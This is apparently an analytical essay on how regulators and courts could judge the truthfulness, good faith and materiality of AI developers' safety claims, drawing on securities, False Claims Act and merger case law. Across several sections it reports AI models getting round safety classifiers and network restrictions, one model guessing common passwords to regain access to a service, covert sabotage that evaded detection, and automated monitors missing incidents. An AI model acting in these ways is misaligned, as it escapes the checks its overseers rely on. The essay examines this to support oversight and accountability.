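Developers can get such facts wrong without noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. If a company had supported a rating during those months by saying that its classifiers had no gaps, it would have sincerely made a false claim. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic amended it to clarify that it had red-teamed only one key component of a monitoring system.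 Anyone who assumed that the full system had been tested would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Claims can also lose their qualifications when they are summarized. In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote that monitoring had found no "oversight evasion". In the detailed assessment, it made the much narrower claim that automated monitoring had found no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion". Opus 5 had sometimes tried to get round safety classifiers and network restrictions, which many people would call evading oversight. Anthropic disclosed those attempts just before the broad claim, so a careful reader would probably not be misled, but quoting the broad claim alone could mislead people badly.

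### What a reader expects behind an opinion

People who read a formal opinion assume that the speaker has looked into the matter. The Supreme Court's example in *Omnicare* was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The opinion might be sincere, but investors would be surprised to learn that it had so little basis. An AI developer would be in the same position if it called the risk from misalignment low before anyone had read the monitoring logs, or after its own alignment team had concluded that the risk was high.

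The Court did not require speakers to disclose every fact that weighs against their opinions. If six senior lawyers approved Omnicare's contracts and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company could leave out the doubts. A developer can likewise usually leave out one engineer's disagreement, but probably not if that engineer ran the monitoring and thought it didn't work.

Anthropic published a good deal of evidence against its own "very low" rating for Opus 5, so the rating is hard to attack for omissions. The model tried to get around restrictions, or to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. After a service accidentally logged out an intermediate version of the model, that version tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In tests of covert sabotage, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models, though less often than Mythos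 Preview. It also showed elevated awareness of being tested. Anthropic explained why it thought none of this changed the rating, and an expert who disagrees can argue from the same facts.

If the people responsible for the rating knew by 24 July about the incidents that led to the later change to "low", and considered them important, leaving them out could have made "very low" misleading. If they didn't know, they gave an honest opinion that later evidence weakened. Dated incident records would show which case applies.

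### What OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

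The phrase "cannot rule out" is harder to judge. OpenAI had also used it about the High level when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The phrase describes the company's evidence, so the August statement could be true whichever level Astra had reached. A company could honestly use it whether it put the chance that a model had reached the level at 2% or 98%.

If a developer already had proof that its model was Critical, saying "We cannot rule it out" would be literally true, but the audience would think the developer didn't know. Under *Omnicare*, that would count as leaving out the basis for an opinion. An inspector who hears the phrase should ask which tests the developer had finished when it made the statement, what result would have ruled the capability out, and how likely its staff thought the model was to have the capability.

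### Can an expert's judgement be false?

*Omnicare* deals with what the speaker believed, stated and left out. It doesn't settle whether an authority can prove a professional judgement false by calling an expert who disagrees with it. Two federal appeals courts have answered that question differently in cases about dying patients.

Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays for hospice care if doctors certify that a patient is terminally ill, meaning expected to live six months or less. In Justia's *United States v. Aseracare, Inc* (2019), three former employees said that the hospice company AseraCare had billed Medicare for patients without adequate grounds. The government took up their case under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for public money. Its main evidence was an expert's opinion that AseraCare's doctors were wrong, although the government conceded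 that the doctors held their own opinion honestly and reasonably, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), which supported AseraCare.

A jury found that AseraCare had submitted false claims for 104 of 123 patients. Troutman Pepper's *Eleventh Circuit Says Difference Of Opinion Does Not Establish Falsity* describes how the trial judge then decided that the jury had received the wrong instruction about falsity, ordered a new trial, and ruled for AseraCare without holding one. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that a reasonable disagreement between experts doesn't make a judgement false, and that the government must prove an "objective falsehood". But it sent the case back so that the government could rely on the whole record, not just the trial evidence.

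The law firm Riker Danzig lists the court's examples of an objective falsehood. A doctor might certify that a patient is dying without examining the medical records, without believing it, or when no reasonable doctor could have reached that conclusion from the records. The court distinguished an earlier case, *United States v. Paulus*, about a heart doctor's readings of diagnostic tests. Midpage's *United States v. Aseracare, Inc* (2019) explains that such readings are objectively verifiable, so experts can show that a doctor misreported them.

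Six months later, in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the requirement of an objective falsehood. The employees' expert thought that records at another hospice company did not support some of its certifications, but the company's expert found them defensible, according to Midpage. The trial court had ruled for the company because a "mere difference of opinion" could not prove falsity, according to Dinsmore's *Two Circuits Hold the FCA Does Not Require "Objective Falsity"*. In an earlier decision quoted by Mintz (2020), a court in the same circuit had listed "scientific judgments" on which reasonable people may differ among the things that "cannot be false".

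The Third Circuit held that a doctor's judgement can be false, and that an opposing expert's testimony is enough to put the question to a jury. The abstract of *Hospice Care’s Adventures in Fraudland* (2021), a law review article, makes the slightly stronger claim that such testimony is enough to demonstrate falsity. A jury can still believe the hospice's expert instead. The government must also prove that the hospice knew its claims were false, and Troutman Pepper (2021) expected later cases to depend on that.

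### Which rule suits alignment claims?

*AseraCare* is the better rule for a bare rating such as "very low". Hospice doctors find out how long their patients live, but alignment researchers have no comparable outcomes, so an Attorney General could find a qualified expert to dispute almost any rating. The *Druding* rule also depends on a protection that the state AI laws lack. Under the False Claims Act, a doctor who made an honest judgement isn't liable even if a jury rejects it, because the government can't prove the knowledge the Act requires. An AI developer would have only the good-faith defence, which requires more than honesty, so many developers would stop publishing their opinions.

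*AseraCare* could excuse nearly any rating of a system's alignment. Experts disagree so widely about alignment that an authority will rarely be able to show that no reasonable expert could have given a particular rating. The authority will do better to examine the evidence behind the rating. An expert who reviews a developer's monitoring logs and finds that the developer missed half the incidents has shown a factual error, much as another cardiologist could by rereading a patient's scans.

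*Druding* applies better where a law or safety framework sets conditions for giving a rating. The Third Circuit was concerned with what it called legal falsity, a failure to meet statutory or regulatory requirements, and Medicare's rules require records that support the doctor's prognosis. Suppose a framework allows a "low" rating only after an adequate independent test of the company's monitoring. If the company publishes that rating after a test that outside experts consider worthless, the court should hear their testimony, because the rating also implies that the company met the condition.

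### Testing forecasts together

Hospice doctors' prognoses can be tested as a group even if no single one can be. If a hospice certifies 1,000 patients as likely to die within six months and 700 are alive a year later, its prognoses were poor, even if each one seemed defensible when it was made.

If a developer puts the chance of an incident at 5% and the incident happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But if the developer makes many 5% forecasts, about 5% of the events should occur. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is calibrated.

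For 40 independent events, each with a 5% chance, the expected number is two. The probability of exactly k events is:

C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 40. Adding up the terms from k upwards gives the chance of seeing at least that many:

| Events out of 40 | Chance of at least this many if 5% is right |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
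| 6 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.07% |

A calibrated forecaster would see eight or more events in about one in 1,400 sets. If eight happen, the developer's probabilities were almost certainly too low, though we can't tell from the count whether the developer understated them on purpose.

This calculation fails if the events share a cause. Suppose the 40 forecasts fall into five groups of eight, and all eight events in a group depend on the same monitoring system, so they happen together or not at all. The chance of at least eight events is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so eight events would not be very surprising.

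Forty forecasts are also too few to catch a developer that exaggerates risk. If each event has a true chance of 5%, there is a 13% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none would not show that 5% was too high. The developer must also commit to the whole list in advance, without padding it with easy forecasts about unrelated matters.

### Catastrophes are too rare to score

A developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" is hard to check against its record, because there will be too few catastrophes to score it on. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model per year, but the true chance is ten times higher. The chance of no catastrophe in ten model-years is 99% if the developer is right and 90% if it is wrong, so an inspector can learn almost nothing from a clean record. After 100 model-years, the figures are 90% and 37%, which makes a clean record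 more informative, but by then the early models would be long out of date.

The models also differ too much to be treated as repeated cases of the same thing. In its Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic argued that the absence of signs of dangerous, coherent goals in earlier models was some reason to expect the same of the next one. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases.

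A developer can forecast smaller, more common events, such as how often a model will try to get round a network restriction, or what share of staged sabotage attempts its monitors will catch. Opus 5's rate, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, would have been worth forecasting before release. If a developer keeps getting such forecasts wrong, the inspector has a reason to distrust its claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". Even with a good forecasting record, the developer might still be wrong about catastrophes, because they may need a combination of failures that it has never seen.

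### What an inspector can check instead

An inspector who can't score a rating can still check how the company arrived at it. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic separated the risk that the model attempts a harmful action from the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Suppose a company using this method puts the yearly chance of an attempt at 2% and the chance of success at 5%, for a total risk of 0.1%. That total is correct only if 5% is the chance of success for the kind of model that would make an attempt. If such a model would also be unusually good at hiding, the chance of success might be 50%, which would raise the total to 1%.

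She should also ask what the company did when a test stopped giving reassuring results. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out that a model could automate AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, so Anthropic stopped relying on the tasks. It concluded that Opus 5 was below the company's threshold mainly because the model had not seemed close to replacing its researchers in everyday work. Dropping the tasks was sensible, and Anthropic explained why it did so. But the change replaced test scores with staff impressions, so an inspector would want to know whose impressions they were and how the company collected them.

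The inputs to a rating also need checking. Anthropic screened its training environments for flaws that might teach a model to cheat, but it acknowledged that it had not measured how well this screening worked and that it had missed some problems. An inspector could ask how much the final rating depended on this screening. She also needs to know what period the evidence covers. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's mid-August report covered events only up to 15 July.

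Records of disagreement are especially useful where experts disagree this much. Anthropic published the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues with an internal review and an independent one by METR. For Mythos Preview, it planned to let some outside reviewers read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. An inspector should ask for each reviewer's own rating, written before the company settled on its final one. If three of five reviewers wrote "moderate" and the company published "low" without mentioning their ratings, it probably left out something readers would expect to know. If no reviewer disagreed about anything, the inspector should ask how the company chose them.

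Companies also estimate the same risks for their boards, insurers and security teams. If a board paper puts the yearly chance of a serious misalignment incident at 10% while the company tells the inspector that the risk is "low", she should ask why they differ. The board paper may cover much smaller harms. She can ask the head of research to write down a number for "low", with the harm and period it covers, before she opens the board papers.

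## Telling honest error from knowing misstatement

If the board papers contradict what the head of research said, the inspector still doesn't know whether anyone lied, because the same wrong statement can come from bad luck, carelessness or deceit.

### One wrong claim under four standards

Suppose a company's head of research says its model "cannot walk a novice through making a pathogen," and six months later outside researchers show that the model could do so all along. The claim was false, but whether the company is liable depends on how much fault the law requires and on what happened inside the company beforehand.

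| What happened before the statement | No fault needed | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty novices failed despite strong elicitation, and outside experts approved the trial. The researchers later used a method nobody had thought of | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Twenty novices failed with default prompts. The company skipped the stronger elicitation that similar developers use | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
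| An engineer warned that the test software was cutting off the model's answers. The head of research read the warning and didn't rerun the trial | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Four novices succeeded in another trial, and the head of research had seen the result | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Liability without fault is the easiest standard to enforce, because the authority doesn't have to investigate what the company knew or believed. But it also punishes a company whose claim turned out false despite a careful trial, and that company would probably respond by telling the authority as little as it could.

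A knowledge standard rewards ignorance, because a company that skips stronger elicitation never finds out what its model can do and so escapes liability. A recklessness standard covers a developer that ignores a warning, but not one whose staff never looked hard enough to find anything to warn about. A negligence standard covers both, but a judge must then decide what careful testing looks like in a field where good practice changes every few months.

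### Sincere but careless

The state AI laws come close to a negligence standard, because their good-faith defence covers a false statement only if it was reasonable as well as sincere. The company that ran the careful trial would qualify for the defence, but the one that tested 20 novices with default prompts probably would not, even if everyone there believed the claim.

The defence applies to the statement, so the speaker's confidence has to be reasonable too. Twenty failed attempts might justify saying that the model probably can't help a novice, but not that it "cannot".

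A reasonable statement also loses protection if the speaker didn't believe it. Suppose the careful trial supported "cannot", but the head of research, who made the claim, privately thought the participants had been unusually inept and that the model could do it. If the claim turns out to be false, the company can't argue in its defence that the speaker acted in good faith, as it could have if a colleague who believed the claim had made it.

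How much time the speaker had to prepare matters. An engineer who gets a figure slightly wrong in an unexpected conversation deserves more leeway than a company that makes the same mistake in a written summary it had three months to prepare. But even in conversation, the engineer could have said they needed to check the figure.

The wording of the defence doesn't settle who must prove good faith, but courts often place that burden on the party claiming an exemption. If they do so here, a developer that kept poor records of its testing will struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

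### Honest error in science

US rules on scientific misconduct are more lenient toward carelessness. The regulation 42 CFR Part 93 applies to research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services revised it in September 2024, and institutions have had to follow the revised version since 1 January 2026.

The regulation defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes omitting results so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. The definition excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from what the relevant research community accepts, and proof that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The 2024 revision defined recklessness as indifference to a known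 risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

Part 93 doesn't govern AI developers as such, but its distinctions work well on their test results. Say a company runs its virology test twice, gets 31% and 58%, and reports only the 31%:

- If a software fault deleted the higher result and nobody noticed, that is an honest error.
- If the testers thought the 58% run had leaked answers to the model, and explained this in the report, anyone who disagrees has a difference of opinion with them.
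- If they left out the 58% because it was high, they falsified the record.
- If they knew the software sometimes lost results and reported the 31% without checking, they were probably reckless.

If the testers didn't know about the fault but a routine check would have revealed it, they were negligent. Negligence isn't enough for misconduct under Part 93, but the company could still be liable under the state AI laws, so showing that the mistake was honest may not be a full defense.

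The difference makes sense because a misconduct finding can end a scientist's career, while the state laws impose a civil fine on a company that could have afforded to check its claim.

Even if the testers sincerely believe that the 31% run was better, that difference of opinion doesn't explain why they hid the other run.

### Explanations that lawyers find later

When a developer's claim turns out to be wrong, its lawyers will look for an interpretation under which the claim is true. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much such an interpretation can excuse.

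Government health programmes paid pharmacies based on their "usual and customary" prices. Two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, sold many drugs at a discount but reported their higher list prices. For example, Safeway charged $10 for almost all its cash sales of a popular cholesterol drug but reported a usual price between $81 and $109. Whistleblowers, including former insiders, often bring such cases under the False Claims Act, the statute also used in the hospice cases. It covers people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the risk that it is.

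The lower courts ruled for the pharmacies because "usual and customary" was ambiguous. They reasoned that a company whose conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase could not have acted knowingly, whatever it believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the test was what the companies believed when they submitted the claims, not a reading they came up with afterwards. Even if the phrase was ambiguous on its face, a company could have learned what it meant and known that its prices didn't fit.

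*SuperValu* is compatible with *Harra*, the Wilmington Trust case, because *Harra* was decided on falsity, while in *SuperValu* the Court assumed that the claims were false and considered only what the companies knew. If a developer loses the argument about what its words meant, an interpretation its lawyers came up with later won't show that it spoke in good faith.

In an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, internal messages would undermine a good-faith defence if they showed that OpenAI's staff thought the misalignment safeguards were required and looked for another reading as the launch date approached. No such messages are public. *SuperValu* doesn't bind a California court applying SB 53, but its reasoning fits the good-faith half of the defence well.

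### Facebook's claim about WhatsApp accounts

The closest precedent for a developer's false claim about what its own technology can't do comes from the European Commission's 2014 review of Facebook's plan to buy WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could link a person's WhatsApp account to their Facebook account. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook indicated it would be unable to do so reliably. Facebook made the claim in its merger notification form and repeated it in reply to a request for information, according to BetaNews' *Facebook hit with massive fine for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

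The Commission approved the purchase in October 2014. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share some users' phone numbers with Facebook, which involved linking accounts in just the way Facebook had ruled out.

That announcement didn't prove the 2014 claim false, because Facebook might have developed the technology in between. The Commission had to show what was possible in 2014. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* describes how the Commission concluded that automatic matching was already possible then and that Facebook staff knew it.

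The Commission nevertheless made a cautious finding about fault. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the draft decision concluded that Facebook had supplied incorrect or misleading information "at least negligently". An advisory committee of national competition authorities agreed in the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017). Facebook maintained that its errors were unintentional. The merger rules punish both intention and negligence, so the Commission didn't have to decide whether that was true. It had shown that Facebook's staff knew matching was possible, so it could easily conclude that the company should at least have checked with them.

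In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, half for each of the two statements. The previous record for this kind of violation was €50,000, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), and the Commission had never used the higher maximum of 1% of worldwide revenue that the EU introduced in 2004. Mondaq reported that Facebook had admitted the infringement and waived its rights to see the file and have a hearing.

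The fine didn't undo the merger. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* explains that the Commission can revoke an approval that rests on incorrect information. But the Commission said it would have approved this merger even if Facebook had admitted that matching was possible, because it had other grounds for approval and had already considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts.

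Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission impose fines for the same two levels of fault, intent and negligence. If a developer tells the Commission in a formal reply that its model can't do something, but its own engineers have seen the model do it, the Commission could again find negligence without proving who lied. It would need to move faster than it did with Facebook, because that fine came 31 months after the approval, and by then most AI models would have been replaced several times over.

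### The shopping app and its call centre

Prosecutors allege a much more deliberate misstatement by Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping-app company Nate. Nate's app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. According to the complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), Saniger told one investor that it did so more than 90% of the time without human help. Prosecutors say the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre were entering the orders.

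The concealment alleged against Saniger is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about his app's automation rate. A founder could make such a mistake if, for example, his engineers counted an order as automated when software handled most of the steps. But Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard and called the automation rate a trade secret. He also allegedly kept engineers on standby to complete test purchases during product demonstrations, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Someone who believed the app worked would have had little reason to do that.

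Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites earlier reporting that Nate handled between 60% and 100% of transactions manually in 2021, which would put its automation rate between zero and about 40%. Any rate in that range would contradict a claim of more than 90% for that period, so the exact figure is less important.

None of this has been proven, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud. When Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reviewed the case in mid-2026, the criminal case and the SEC's civil suit were both still at an early stage, and no court had ruled on whether he had committed fraud. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel called it the first case over claims about AI to head for trial rather than a settlement.

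Frontier developers will rarely resemble Nate, because their models have real abilities. Disputes about them will usually concern how far an ability goes, and courts have been harder to persuade in such cases. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed investors' claims that TELUS International had exaggerated its AI, partly because the company did have AI capabilities and the investors hadn't identified a specific false claim about a product, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

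### What the records can show

An inspector usually has to infer what people knew from what they wrote and did. The most direct evidence is an internal result that contradicts the statement, and proof that the speaker saw it before making the statement. She should also check what the result meant to the people who produced it. Investors in the drug company Essa argued that patients' exposure to a drug had not reached an internal figure of 300,000, so the company's managers knew their statements were misleading. But the figure was a target for maximum effect, and the drug could work below it. The court dismissed the case in July 2026, as Goodwin's *Eastern District Of Wisconsin Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Fraud Claims* (2026) explains. An inspector could make a similar mistake by reading an AI developer's "target" of 20% on a virology test as a safety limit.

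Drafts can show a writer moving away from the truth. Suppose an early draft reads, "Four novices succeeded with further prompting," and the final version reads, "The model cannot help novices." Whoever made that change may have discovered that the four had prior training in biology. If so, there should be a comment or message about it from the time.

Dissent shows that the speaker was warned, but how the speaker responded is often more revealing. A head of research who reruns a trial before rejecting an engineer's objection has behaved very differently from one who removes the engineer from the email thread.

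A company's decision not to run a test can also be evidence of a knowing misstatement. The battery maker Enovix bought factory equipment that repeatedly failed tests at the supplier's site, and its executives allegedly waived the testing requirement in secret. The company then told shareholders in a letter that the next tests would follow "factory acceptance testing already performed at the vendor's facility". The testing had taken place, but the company didn't mention the failures. Nobody has yet proved the allegations. According to Mondaq's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict For Exxon And Its Officers*, a court refused in April 2026 to let investors sue as a group, for reasons related to the share price. AI developers also skip tests for innocent reasons, such as cost or a shortage of biologists. A message such as "Let's not run that one, because we'd have to report it" would be damaging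 because it would show that the developer skipped the test to avoid reporting the result.

SB 53 should help create some of this evidence. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a large developer must give employees who work on critical risks an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on its investigation. A complaint through that channel would show when the company received a warning. Developers must also keep, for five years, the information they redact from their published documents, though this doesn't cover ordinary drafts and messages.

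The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear after a lie than after a mistake. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion of deceit, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds an unexplained deletion in a draft, which she thinks is eight times as likely after a lie as after a mistake. The odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 64 to 9, or 88%. That would be enough for a civil case but not for a criminal conviction. Her estimates will be rough, and evidence is rarely independent, but the calculation is a useful check on how much a single piece of evidence can prove.

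### Pressure to find that a model is safe

A motive to lie is weak evidence of lying, because honest developers have it too. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky nevertheless said he didn't believe this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable calls.

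Karnofsky has an interest in defending Anthropic's past decisions, but he volunteered a damaging fact about them, which makes his account more credible. Treating his description of the pressure as a confession would be a mistake.

Pressure can bias a company's estimates even when each one is reasonable. Suppose that, in each of several cases, experts could reasonably put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold anywhere between 30% and 60%. If the company always settles near 30%, each estimate is defensible, but together they are biased low. This can happen without anyone lying, because people under pressure may ask for one more check when a result is unwelcome and accept a welcome result straight away. Each statement might qualify for the good-faith defence, so an inspector has to compare many of them and check whether the company scrutinised reassuring results as hard as alarming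 ones.

An inspector should also question a result that falls just inside a limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Whether or not that argument was sound, outsiders could challenge it. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking model scored 49%, just under the limit. Better training may explain that score, but an inspector should ask how many times xAI ran the test and what the other scores were.

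### When nobody knew the whole truth

In a large company, the person who makes a statement may not know the fact that makes it false. Suppose an evaluator has a virology result of 58%, and a policy officer who never speaks to the evaluator writes to the state that no test exceeded 40%. American courts have disagreed about whether a company in this situation "knew" its statement was false.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. The court reasoned that a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing information among its staff.

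A Texas jury recently received the opposite instruction in a case where investors accused Exxon of misstating its oil reserves and the value of its gas assets. The judge told the jurors that the company could have the required state of mind only if a single official had it, and that they could not combine what different employees knew. They found for Exxon. According to Mondaq, the official could be the person who signed the statement, or someone who approved it or "furnished information or language" for it. Under this instruction, if the evaluator had sent the policy officer the lower scores for the filing and left out the 58%, the evaluator's knowledge could count against the company.

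The *Exxon* approach suits criminal fraud, where it would be strange to convict a company of lying when no person in it lied. Under a civil candor duty, it gives developers a reason to keep the people who write filings away from the people who run tests. A negligence standard avoids this problem, as the Facebook case shows. The authority can ask why the policy officer didn't check with the evaluation team, without combining two people's knowledge into one guilty mind. In the state laws, that question falls under the reasonableness half of the defence. A company has a much better case if whoever wrote each filing had to ask every test team for contradictory results, and one team falsely answered "none", than if it never asked.

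### Reports written by AI systems

A developer may also make a false statement because an AI system wrote it or produced the ratings behind it. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, for instance, uses AI models to probe another model and grade its behaviour. If the grading model misses half the incidents, the published score may be badly wrong even though no person knew about the missed incidents.

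The company still chose to publish the score. Courts have treated lawyers and experts who submit AI-generated material the same way. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington State disposed of a lawsuit over a food supplement after finding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a chatbot, according to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*. The expert may not have known the citations were false, but he could have looked them up. A developer that passes on a model's report without checking it may sincerely believe the report, but it will struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

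How much checking is enough depends on the claim. Suppose a grading model reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 40 as misbehaviour. Staff read those 40, agree with 30 of the flags, and the company reports a rate of 0.3%. Nobody has checked the 9,960 transcripts the model didn't flag. If staff read a random 299 of those and find no misbehaviour, the upper bound on the share that the model missed is still 1%, or about 100 transcripts. The true total could then be about 130 transcripts, more than four times the reported figure.

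Planting known examples can be more efficient. If staff insert 100 transcripts containing misbehaviour and the grader catches 90, it probably misses about a tenth of real cases, so the 30 confirmed cases suggest a total of about 33. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company should also use a different model or human readers for part of the check, because a grader may share blind spots with a closely related model.

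An AI system can also produce a warning that nobody reads. If a monitor flags 40 attempts to evade security and the company tells the inspector there were none, it is hard to say that anyone knew this was false. Even the *Bank of New England* rule counts only what employees know. But a company that installs a monitor and ignores its alerts is at least negligent, and if managers knew the alerts were going unread, they were probably reckless.

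Warnings from AI systems can be wrong too. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its AI had made false accusations about him, including that he had a criminal record. He also relied on the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the system unreliable and then rely on its statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) describes how a Delaware judge let the case continue in July 2026 without finding that the number was right, because at that stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

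Google has a fair point, because language models often invent precise figures. The company's own server records would be much better evidence. But a developer that dismisses its model's admissions as unreliable can't treat the same model's reassuring reports as a reasonable basis for a safety claim, unless it has tested how accurate those reports are.

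## Judging materiality when the risk is poorly understood

Even if the inspector has shown that a company's statement was false and that the company was careless, the state AI laws still require the falsehood to be material. Materiality is easy to judge when it's clear what the authority would have done had it known the truth. But an authority looking at a frontier model often has no settled view of which results should worry it, so nobody can say with confidence whether a different result would have changed what it did.

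The state laws don't define "materially." American courts have developed four main tests in other fields, and these can lead to opposite results on the same facts.

### Four tests and one withheld result

In the earlier example, the head of research reports the 31% virology score and withholds the 58%. Suppose the authority can delay the model's release but has no fixed pass mark, and that last year it let another company release a model after seeing a score of 60%.

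| Test | Main cases | Question for the judge | Is the withheld 58% material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of influencing the decision | *Kungys* (1988), *Gaudin* (1995) | Could the falsehood have affected the official decision? | Yes. Officials might have asked for more tests |
| Important to a reasonable investor | *TSC* (1976), *Basic* (1988) | Is there a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the fact important? | Probably, if an official takes the investor's place |
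| Would have changed the outcome | *Therasense* (2011) | Would the authority have decided differently if it had known? | Unknown, though last year's decision suggests not |
| The authority's actual conduct | *Escobar* (2016) | What does the authority do when it knows the truth? | Probably not, because it accepted 60% |

In *Kungys v. United States*, a man had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for a visa and later for citizenship. The government accused him of taking part in wartime killings in Lithuania and wanted to revoke his citizenship. The Supreme Court asked whether the falsehood had a natural tendency to influence the official decision. That is a low standard, because the falsehood need not have influenced anyone, but the government still failed to meet it because it had not shown that the true date and place would predictably have led officials to a fact that disqualified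 him.

The Court applied the same test to section 1001 in *United States v. Gaudin* and held that a jury must decide whether a statement was material. To do that, the jury has to know what decision the agency was trying to make. Under the state AI laws, a developer could argue that there was no decision to influence, because no state agency has to approve a frontier model before release. But officials still decide whether to ask questions, open an investigation or warn the public, and the 58% figure could affect any of those decisions.

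In *TSC Industries v. Northway*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a fact as material just because an investor *might* find it important. It reasoned that companies would otherwise bury shareholders in trivia. *Basic v. Levinson* concerned a possible merger. The Court said that the importance of such an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even a small chance of a huge event can be material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who study AI risk reason the same way, and calls for securities regulators to require AI disclosures on this basis.

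But investors care mainly about losses to the company. Strauss and colleagues' examples of material AI incidents include major service outages and losing access to another firm's model, neither of which necessarily endangers anyone outside the company. A model that can help make a pathogen may cost its developer nothing until someone uses it for that purpose. So a judge who borrows this test for a safety law should ask what a reasonable public-safety official would find important.

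Before *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*, courts had been cancelling patents because applicants withheld fairly minor information, and frightened applicants had responded by sending examiners piles of marginal documents. The Federal Circuit therefore held in that case that withheld information is normally material only if knowing it would have led the patent office to refuse the patent. The court made an exception for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit.

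*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* arose from the death of a teenager whose mental health clinic used unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The Supreme Court considered when breaking a rule makes a claim for public money materially false. If the government regularly pays such claims in full despite knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence that the violation isn't material.

The tests in *Therasense* and *Escobar* both suit authorities with long records of similar decisions. A new AI regulator has no such record, and if it has never delayed a release, it would struggle to prove that it would have delayed the one in question. Under either test, lying is therefore less risky when the regulator is reluctant to delay releases.

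### The fault under North Anna

The American nuclear regulator had to judge materiality without settled standards in the 1970s, when the Virginia Electric and Power Company wanted to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Van Pelt (1976) quoted siting rules in which the regulator admitted that it had too little experience to write detailed standards.

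In 1970 a local geology professor told VEPCO's engineer at the site that he had seen serious faulting (breaks along which the rock had moved). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), the engineer didn't realize how significant this was and didn't tell his superiors. The regulator issued permits for the first two reactors in 1971. On 30 April 1973, about a week after beginning its own study of the fault, VEPCO filed a safety report claiming that faulting at the site was "neither known nor is it suspected". It also failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at licensing hearings and held back reports by its geology consultant.

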